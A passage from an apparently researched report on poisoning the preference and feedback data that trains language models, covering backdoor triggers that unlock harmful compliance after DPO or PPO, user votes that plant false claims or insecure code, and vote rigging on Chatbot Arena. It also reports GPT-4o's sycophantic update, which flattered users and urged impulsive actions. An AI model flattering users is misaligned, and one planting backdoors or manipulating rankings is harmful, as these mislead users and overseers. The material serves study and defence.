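The results of all these attacks change if the fine-tuning data is poisoned as well. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They poisoned a small fraction of the 4,500 examples of refusals to harmful requests in their fine-tuning data, and then part of the Anthropic harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr had used. They measured success by how often the final model complied with a harmful request that contained the trigger.

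Before preference training, poisoning 2 percent of the refusals (90 examples) produced compliance with more than 90 percent of such requests. Preference training on clean data then reduced compliance to nearly zero, with either DPO or PPO. Poisoning only the reward model's data also had almost no effect, even when 5 percent of it was poisoned. A security team that tested either attack alone would have concluded that the system was safe, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion".

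When Sanderson and colleagues combined the two attacks, the backdoor came back in the three larger models but not in the smallest, even with 10 percent of the reward model's data poisoned. They infer that clean preference training had only deactivated the backdoor planted during fine-tuning. This fits the explanation of why PPO resists poisoning. A model with a dormant backdoor presumably still produces an occasional harmful answer, which a poisoned reward model can then reward.

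With DPO, poisoning the preference pairs alone was enough, because DPO trains on the labelled answers themselves and the model does not have to produce a harmful one first. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5 percent of the pairs led to compliance with 92.8 percent of triggered requests, and 2 percent led to full compliance. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the preference pairs also gave full compliance. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5 percent, but the two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The split attack altered about 450 examples, compared with about 640 for the attack on DPO alone.

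The result for PPO seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's from 2023, in which poisoning 5 percent of the data produced a backdoor. They had also left the poisoned data in the fine-tuning stage, but this may not fully explain the difference, because they say their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. The newer experiment also used different models, which had learned from thousands of explicit refusals. The 5 percent figure comes from one set-up and is not a general threshold for RLHF.

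The evidence that separate attackers could help each other is limited. The strongest results came from using the same trigger in both stages, which would require one attacker with access to both datasets or several who coordinate. With different triggers, the preference trigger still worked well after DPO. After PPO, with 1 percent of the refusals and 3 percent of the reward model's data poisoned, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had hardly any. The success rates are also a poor measure of how much harm the answers could do, since a reply that merely agreed to help counted as compliance.

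In a longer sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, a clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so thoroughly that a poisoned reward model could not bring it back. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted when the reward model was also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues add that training on verifiable rewards uses no preference labels, so false ones cannot affect it.

### An ordinary user with prompts and votes

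End users can poison the training data only by getting the model to produce a false statement and then giving it a thumbs-up, because they cannot edit the dataset or write the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who does this repeatedly. Its main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

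One false claim concerned an animal that does not exist. In a test with two options, the model picked the false one 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 percent afterwards, depending on how the user had phrased the prompts. Since 51 percent is close to chance, the weaker attack removed the model's preference for the correct option without really establishing a preference for the false one. The stronger attack made the model favour the false claim. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 percent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so that kind of test would not have exposed the attack.

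These effects mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions, with no options to choose from. The model then generally gave the answers it would have given before the attack, about both the invented animal and the financial news. This held for datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40 percent poisoned. The exception was a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where false claims appeared in 16 percent of open-ended answers. Few real services would accept so much hostile feedback without anyone noticing.

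Much of this weakness comes from the user being restricted to prompts and votes. When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers straight into the training data as responses to the target questions, again with a share of 10 percent, the model gave them in 93 percent of open-ended answers, so KTO can evidently teach a model false claims. But the user's votes apply to answers given in an artificial context, and what the model learns there carries over only partly to a plain question.

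Insecure code was a much easier target. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model included a particular security flaw in 60 percent of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. The attacks on PPO and best-of-N sampling are consistent with this. A program with this kind of security flaw still runs, so the person who asked for it may never notice the flaw.

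The effects under DPO were small. With the same 10 percent share, Hillel and colleagues report a false-choice rate of 11 percent in the multiple-choice test, relative to the model before training, and false claims in 5 percent of open-ended answers. They call these results comparable to those under KTO, but the multiple-choice figure under KTO was 51 to 65 percent. The experiment shows that the attack is not unique to KTO, but not that DPO is equally vulnerable.

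| Source and attacker | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share | Model and training | Effect | Did it reach the trained model's own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: annotator | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | Llama 2, 7B and 13B; reward model | Accuracy on triggered inputs fell from 75% to 44% | No |
| Rando and Tramèr: annotator | Prompts and labels | 5% | Llama 2, 7B and 13B; PPO | Trigger unlocked harmful answers | Yes |
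| Wang and colleagues: annotator | Labels only | 5% | LLaMA 7B; PPO | Longer answers than the clean model's for 73% of prompts | Yes |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues: supplier of data | Whole pairs, plus fine-tuning examples | 1% to 5% | FLAN-T5 11B; best-of-N | Wanted mentions of companies and groups | In 18 of 24 attacks |
| Fu and colleagues: supplier of data | Whole pairs | 3% | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B; DPO | Planted mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 points | Strongly in some models, hardly in others |
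| Sanderson and colleagues: supplier of data | Preference data only | 5% | Llama-3 8B and Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B; PPO | Almost none | No |
| Sanderson and colleagues: supplier of data | Preference data, plus 2% of refusals | 5% | Same models; PPO | Trigger unlocked harmful answers | Yes, except in the smallest model |
| Sanderson and colleagues: supplier of data | Preference data only | 1.5% | Qwen3 1.7B; DPO | Compliance with 92.8% of triggered requests | Yes |
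| Hillel and colleagues: end user | Prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 | Zephyr 7B; KTO | False claim chosen in 51% to 65% of tests, up from 5% | Mostly not |
| Hillel and colleagues: end user | Prompts and votes | 50% of 10,000 | 7B model; KTO | False claims in 16% of open-ended answers | In a minority of answers |
| Hillel and colleagues: end user | Prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 | Zephyr 7B; KTO | Insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers | Yes |
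| Hillel and colleagues: end user | Prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 | 7B model; DPO | 11% in multiple-choice tests | In 5% of open-ended answers |

### Does the number matter, or the share?

Two hundred hostile votes make up 10 percent of a dataset of 2,000 votes, but only 0.002 percent of a dataset of ten million. If an attack's success depends on the number of hostile votes, one determined person could corrupt a popular chatbot in a few evenings, but if it depends on their share, the same attack would take a million of the ten million votes.

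The best evidence for the number needed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish in response to a trigger. A hundred of them failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

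Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5-turbo. For Llama, increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These experiments tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not preference labelling. In both, the attacker supplies the exact text the model learns to reproduce, which avoids the obstacle that stopped most of the false labels in PPO. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, but it slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

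Experiments on labels give conflicting results about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. Hillel and colleagues found evidence for the number. In their multiple-choice tests on financial news, 100 poisoned examples still led to the false answer 73 percent of the time when mixed with 10,000 clean examples. Their open-ended tests are inconclusive because the only run that produced false claims had both more poisoned examples and a higher share of them than the other runs.

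Rando and Tramèr think that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. One pass through data with a 5 percent share produced a stronger backdoor than two passes at 3 percent, even though it exposed the model to fewer poisoned prompts (about 2,130 compared with 2,550). This is rather weak evidence, since a repeated prompt probably teaches the model less than a new one. The experiments of Fu and colleagues cannot separate the two effects, because they kept the size of the dataset fixed and the number therefore rose with the share.

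Both sides could be right, because false labels are offset mainly by honest labels on the same question. As in the earlier example of a hundred labellers, the outcome depends on the proportion of honest to false labels on that question. Labels on unrelated questions have much less effect, however many there are. An attacker who wants to change the model's answer to a common question has to outweigh everyone else who voted on it, but one who votes a hundred times on an obscure product that nobody else asks about has cast every vote on that product, whatever the size of the dataset.

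The experiments' set-ups fit this account. The clean data of Hillel and colleagues was general feedback with little bearing on the false claims, and they suggest that this is why it failed to cancel the poison. In the fine-tuning tests of Souly and colleagues, the harmless instructions grew a hundredfold, but the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests always matched the poisoned ones in number, so the attacker's share of the directly relevant data never changed. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, used a dataset about harmlessness, in which most of the clean labels pushed the model away from the behaviour the attacker wanted.

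This is still a conjecture. None of these experiments tested it directly by keeping the number of hostile labels fixed while adding honest labels on the same questions. If it is right, a large volume of feedback protects a model's answers to popular questions but does little for rare ones. A question containing a trigger is the extreme case, because the trigger appears only in the attacker's data.

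### From small open models to commercial systems

All the preference experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the models were much smaller. The only commercial model that any of these researchers poisoned was GPT-3.5-turbo, using supervised fine-tuning. Hillel and colleagues also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43 percent of trials. A user could therefore get a much stronger model to produce false answers to vote for, but the researchers did not test how those votes would affect the model.

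The results on model size do not support a confident extrapolation in either direction. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found opposite trends in different model families, and in the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues only the smallest model escaped the attack. There is no sign that larger models are reliably safer.

Researchers simulated the labellers by altering existing datasets or inventing a user's votes, and then trained the model once. In a real learning loop, the model changes and people label its new output. A hostile annotator could see which false labels had an effect and adapt, and honest annotators could notice the strange new behaviour and rate it lower. Rando and Tramèr could not test this because their comparisons contained answers from Anthropic's earlier models, not from the ones they were training.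 Some of their models also produced malformed text, which later rounds of labelling might have corrected.

The simulated attackers also ran no risk of being caught. A company that collects labels may limit how many votes it accepts from one account, compare annotators with each other or leave most user feedback out of training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. Developers publish so little about their labels that outsiders cannot work out what share of the data a few hundred false votes would be, or whether those votes would reach the training data at all.

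## Have hostile users corrupted deployed systems through feedback?

Hostile users have tried. Google employees saw spammers send Gmail false reports in bulk, though the published account does not say whether the spam filter got worse. Showing that such an attack succeeded would require evidence that people gave false feedback, that the operator trained a model on it, and that this changed the model's behaviour. Each of the best-known cases lacks evidence for at least one of these.

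### Spammers and Gmail's filter

When Gmail puts a legitimate message in the spam folder, the recipient can label it "not spam". A spammer with enough accounts can send spam to them and falsely label it the same way. If the filter trains on these labels, it becomes more tolerant of the spammer's messages. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) calls this model skewing. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

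This is the best-supported case of hostile labelling against a deployed system, because Google could see the reports arrive, but it is still one company's account, in a blog post meant as an overview. Bursztein does not give the number of false reports, explain how Google told them apart from honest mistakes, or say whether any of them reached the training data. The spammers made several attempts within a few months, which could mean that an early one had worked or just that trying took little effort.

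His advice to other developers suggests that user reports did influence the filter. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same person. He also recommends running a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before launch, to see how much the verdicts change. These precautions would have little point if reports never entered the training data. But if Gmail followed this advice at the time, the attacks may have had little effect. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through.

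### False flags

The opposite attack is to report legitimate content as abusive so that a platform removes it or punishes its owner. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and says people use it against competitors, for revenge or to cover their own tracks. He reproduces a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. His most prominent example is from 2017, when a group from the forum 4chan tried to drag down the rating of CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores with thousands of one-star ratings.

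The ratings were a real, coordinated attack, but Bursztein does not describe any model that learned from them. Ratings can lower an app's rank directly, and false flags can also do harm without any model learning from them, for example if a platform automatically hides a post after fifty complaints. Bursztein advises against linking feedback to penalties so directly, and recommends first checking whether the feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals.

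Whether false flags also corrupt a moderation model depends on what the platform uses as the label. If it trains only on the verdicts of moderators who reviewed the post, a false flag mostly wastes a moderator's time. If it trains on the flags themselves, the next version may treat similar posts as abusive, including posts by people whom nobody flagged. Bursztein's definition of the attack covers this corruption of the model, but none of his examples shows that it happened.

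He adds that attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people's content, hoping the platform will punish them for it. A platform that penalises whoever seems to benefit from manipulation therefore gives attackers another way to harm people.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it began posting racist and otherwise offensive messages. People often cite it as a model that its users poisoned. Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice president who apologised for it, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. His statement is good evidence that hostile users caused the offensive posts, but it does not explain how.

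PCWorld noted that Lee had not said how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had both repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning. Adding phrases to its vocabulary could mean that Tay stored them and reused them in other conversations, or that Microsoft's system updated the underlying model from the conversations. Only updating the model would be poisoning in the sense of the laboratory experiments.

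Microsoft wrote on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which suggests some kind of adaptation. But the same sentence described this as a way to personalise the experience, which Tay could have done by remembering facts about each user. Even if Microsoft did retrain the model within hours, users supplied conversation, not judgments of Tay's answers. The incident shows that people will organise to make a public chatbot misbehave, but it is very little evidence about whether they can do so through labels.

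### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed research on hostile voting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, as a developer would when training a reward model, but each chatbot gets a single score that determines its rank.

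A dishonest voter must first identify which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this is fairly easy. The researchers asked 22 models the same prompts many times and trained simple classifiers on the words in their answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified most target models more than 95 percent of the time. Building them cost about $440. A model's own developer would find this even easier, since it could log all its model's answers and look for a match.

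The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever it seems to appear and otherwise abstains. They added the simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones from the site's history.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

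The attacker must submit far more prompts than votes because any one model appears in fewer than 2 percent of comparisons. Models near the bottom of the ranking are usually easier to move because they have fewer honest votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use the other 98 percent of votes, which don't involve the attacker's model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on each other, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score. Suppose the attacker wants to promote model A, which visitors have compared only with model C, and A won three quarters of the time. A's score is then C's score plus ln 3 (about 1.1). False votes for C against other models raise C's score, and A's score rises by the same amount. The attacker can also vote against whichever model ranks just above A.

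Min and colleagues simulated this using the same site's voting history and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes with rigging, compared with one place over the same number of ordinary votes.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, replaced the heavy computation with a simple rule: vote for the target model if it appears, and otherwise vote for the worse answer. They tested it on a public file of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models, and compared it with a slower method that recalculates the ranking before every vote. With either method, some models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. With up to 10,000 false votes, the slower method raised models by as many as 20 places and the simple rule by as many as 15. Ten thousand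 votes were about a tenth of the file, a much larger share than in the other two studies.

Two of the attacks that Fleisig and colleagues studied require no false votes. In one, the attacker enters copies of a model that loses to the target but tends to beat the target's rivals. Adding ten copies lifted one target from 19th place to 4th, although most targets rose between one and seven places. In the other, the attacker votes honestly but submits only prompts that suit the target, for example in a language that it handles unusually well. The researchers simulated this by duplicating real votes in the target's most favourable language. An operator could not detect this attack by looking for dishonest votes, because the bias comes from the choice of prompts. When the researchers combined all their attacks, one model rose 45 places.

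When the top two models are close, even fewer votes can decide their order. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by deleting two of 57,477 votes. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers used an algorithm to find the two most influential votes, and voters cannot delete other people's votes, so this was not an attack.

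### What the operators changed

All these results come from simulations, because the researchers did not want to contaminate the live ranking. Both 2025 teams warned the operators, in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. By January 2025 the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs.

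These measures make each account and each vote more expensive, so $440 is the cost of attacking an unprotected site, not the real one. The researchers who worked with the operators concede that a well-funded attacker could still hire people to vote. They also tested detecting malicious users by their unusual preferences. When the target was absent, this method caught attackers who voted at random but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made the second group detectable too, but it also misled everyone else.

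In a note to the same paper in January 2025, the operators said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, though an attacker who imitated ordinary voters might have escaped notice. The incentive to manipulate it has probably grown since then. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, points to a bet on the website Polymarket on which company's model will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. Someone with no connection to any AI developer could therefore profit from a few well-timed votes. The simulations do not show how many of those votes would get past Arena's current defences.

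### From a ranking to a training run

A false vote on Arena changes the chatbots' scores but does not itself change how they answer. It can change a model's behaviour only if someone trains on the vote or makes a decision because of it.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched the site, announced that it was sharing users' preference data to support "research and model improvement". The file that Fleisig and colleagues used is licensed for anyone to train a model on, including commercially. A developer who did so would also be training on any false votes in the file.

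Arena itself trains a reward model on millions of the votes, and its AutoEval service uses this model to score new chatbots before enough people have voted on them. If some of the votes were false, the reward model could learn the bias and apply it to chatbots that did not exist when the attacker voted. Arena reports that, for models released after April 2026, AutoEval's rankings had a correlation of more than 0.98 with those from live votes. This is good evidence that the reward model imitates the voters, but it would not reveal a manipulation that affected both the training votes and the live ones. AutoEval evaluates chatbots and does not train them, so even here a false vote would at first distort only a score.

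Developers may also respond to the ranking itself. LMArena tells its users that their preferences have "changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. LMArena does not name these models, and it has an interest in presenting its votes as influential. The claim is still plausible, because a company that tests several versions of a chatbot on the site could release the one that scores best. Rigged votes could then determine which version the public gets, even if no developer trained on them.

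### Commercial language models

None of these accounts documents a confirmed case of preference poisoning in a commercial language model. Hillel and colleagues, like the other researchers who poisoned preference data, did so only in experiments. The best-known user-feedback failure in a commercial chatbot, the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, involved no attacker.

The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence of safety, because outsiders are unlikely to hear about an attack. They know about the attempts on Gmail because a Google employee chose to describe them. Developers of language models seldom publish how many user votes they train on or how many they discard as suspicious. A company that discovered an attack might also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or imitators.

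The company might not discover an attack. In laboratory experiments, poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and an attacker interested in one obscure product would change only answers that few people see. If a user noticed a false answer, it would look like any other language model mistake. To trace it to hostile votes, the company would have to find those votes among all the others, and perhaps retrain the model without them.

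Regardless of what developers disclose, such attacks may be rarer than attacks on spam filters because attackers can't quickly tell whether they worked. A spammer can send a test message and see within minutes whether it reaches the inbox, and someone who rigs votes on Arena can watch the ranking. A user who votes for false answers from a commercial chatbot may have to wait months for the next version, without knowing whether the developer used the votes at all. This makes the attack harder to refine and to sell to a client. The delay and uncertainty are less of an obstacle to an attacker who can first practise by privately training similar open models.

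## What goes wrong when every labeller is honest?

A learning loop can make a model worse even if nobody tries to sabotage it. People may reward answers that please them over answers that are right, as happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Reviewers who see the model's answer before giving their own also tend to accept it, including its errors.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

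By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

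In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI described the votes as one of several causes. It did not report testing a version trained without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the votes contributed.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard test sets, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

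The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same kind of votes it had used in training. If votes favour flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing. The expert testers also considered whether the model followed OpenAI's published principles. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

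### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Under the formula for RLHF, a small bias in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and 55 of 100 labellers prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. At β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed with 10 percent of such claims before training would agree with about 45 percent afterwards.

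*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process in general and proves that gentle training makes the model agree with false claims more often if agreeing answers have higher average rewards than corrections. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can have the same effect even if corrections score better on average. A requester who compares only average scores could therefore miss the danger. The effect nearly vanishes if the model hardly ever agrees with false claims before training, much as PPO could not reinforce harmful answers that the model never produced.

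Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward gaps were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Recruiting more labellers would not close such a gap if the new ones shared the bias, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 55 percent. Discarding labellers who disagree with the rest would not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that annotators share because they work under the same conditions.

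### Do people prefer agreement?

Honest labellers do prefer agreeable answers, but only slightly, and often for good reasons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences for Meta, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's grades matched those of the majority of human judges 92 percent of the time.

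| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annotators | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena's visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

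In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because a user who makes a correct claim should get an answer that agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

The figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is still concerning, because the site's visitors vote on answers to their own messages, which makes them the group most like ChatGPT's users. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high. But the two answers they compare usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for another reason, such as better writing.

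### Sycophancy that comes from elsewhere

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it adopted the user's opinions, and how it responded to people seeking personal advice.

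Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the test on opinions, one model's largest increase (11.7 points) came from later training on verifiable rewards.

These results do not contradict OpenAI's account. The three models are small and learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, not from votes in a live product. Frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy in that data may have come from earlier labellers. In the three models' own preference data, the preferred answers were, on average, slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference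 pairs.

Replacing human labellers with an AI does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. They also found that inserting a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

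### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A different problem arises when a model suggests a label and a person only has to confirm or correct it. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe a broad shift from people producing labels to people checking a model's labels. They warn that models may then learn from data that earlier versions of the same models helped to validate.

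*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how independently people check a model's suggested labels. For each of 200 excerpts from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York, five annotators chose which of 20 themes applied. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted in the form. The full experiment, which also included a second model and conversations from Boston, involved 410 annotators.

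| Measure, for the New York excerpts | Unaided annotators | Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also applied | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five applied | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score when the annotators' majority counts as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

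The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its large apparent improvement came entirely from the standard moving towards them. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about the community. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw the suggestions as plain text found 19.

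The experiment does not show that the suggestions were wrong. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and GPT-4 may have identified some that people had overlooked. The annotators were crowdworkers, and experts might have been less likely to adopt the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues did not retrain a model on the labels, so their results show that annotators' labels move towards the model's, but not how this would affect the next version of a model trained on them.

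### Forty wrong labels

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewers check them all, fix 60 of the errors and leave the correct outputs alone. The next training set contains 40 wrong labels, all of them errors the model already makes.

This could still be progress. If reviewers caught 60 percent of every kind of error, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones for each kind, and the next version would probably make fewer mistakes. But reviewers are likely to catch obvious errors more often than plausible ones. Suppose 50 of the errors are obvious, and reviewers correct them all. The other 50 are plausible and all occur in a group of 60 similar outputs. Reviewers correct only ten of these. They have again corrected 60 errors and missed 40, but all 40 missed errors are now in that group.

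| How 40 wrong labels get into the data | Wrong labels among the 60 similar outputs | Share of those 60 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch obvious and plausible errors equally often | 20 | 33% |
| Reviewers catch the obvious errors and miss most plausible ones | 40 | 67% |
| Reviewers correct all the model's errors but make 40 random mistakes of their own | 2 or 3 | 4% |

In the second case, most labels in this group are wrong, so retraining teaches the model the same mistake again. Random mistakes do less harm because they are scattered, so correct labels on similar outputs outweigh them.

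The accepted errors also make the model look better than it is. If the requester tests the old model against the reviewed labels, the two disagree only on the 60 outputs that reviewers corrected, so the model appears to be 94 percent accurate when its real accuracy is 90 percent. If the reviewers had corrected only 30 errors, it would appear to be 97 percent accurate, so careless reviewing raises the score. If the reviewers had instead made 40 random mistakes, the score would have fallen to about 87 percent (assuming only two possible labels), which might have prompted someone to investigate.

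### When a prediction changes the outcome

In medicine, a wrong prediction can bring about the outcome that seems to confirm it. Suppose a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe it and replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it. Nobody can correct this label, because nobody knows whether treatment would have saved the patient.

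Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using data from about 31,000 intensive care stays. When the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation could change the patient's record from survival to death. The probability of this change represented the doctors' trust in the model and ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

With complete trust, the model wrongly predicted death for a growing share of survivors as the updates continued. With less trust, that share grew more slowly. In one test, the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable while these false alarms increased, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase. In another test, a model that was never updated eventually outperformed one that kept learning from the corrupted records.

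The same four researchers later studied what makes the problem worse, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They use *p* for the probability that a model's error becomes the recorded label. In the example of 1,000 outputs, *p* is 0.4. In most of their simulations, *p* is 1, which represents decisions made without any human correction.

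One comparison supports the idea that it matters which errors remain. The researchers took a model with a 20 percent false alarm rate and corrected half of its false alarms at random. They compared it with a more cautious setting with a 10 percent false alarm rate and no corrections. Both put about the same number of wrong labels into the first update, but the model with random corrections deteriorated less. The cautious setting had removed only borderline errors, while random correction also removed some confident ones.

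A model's own errors are also hard to find afterwards. On data about people's incomes, three methods for detecting wrong labels beat chance at finding random errors, but were worse at finding errors the model had made itself. On credit data, none of the methods beat chance at finding the model's own errors. This makes sense because a label that repeats the model's mistake matches what the model predicts.

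Frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when Adam and colleagues discarded older records, but not when they retrained on everything, including records from before the model was in use. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy they tried was to leave out every new case in which the model had predicted death. This also discards the model's correct predictions of death, and a hospital has few such examples.

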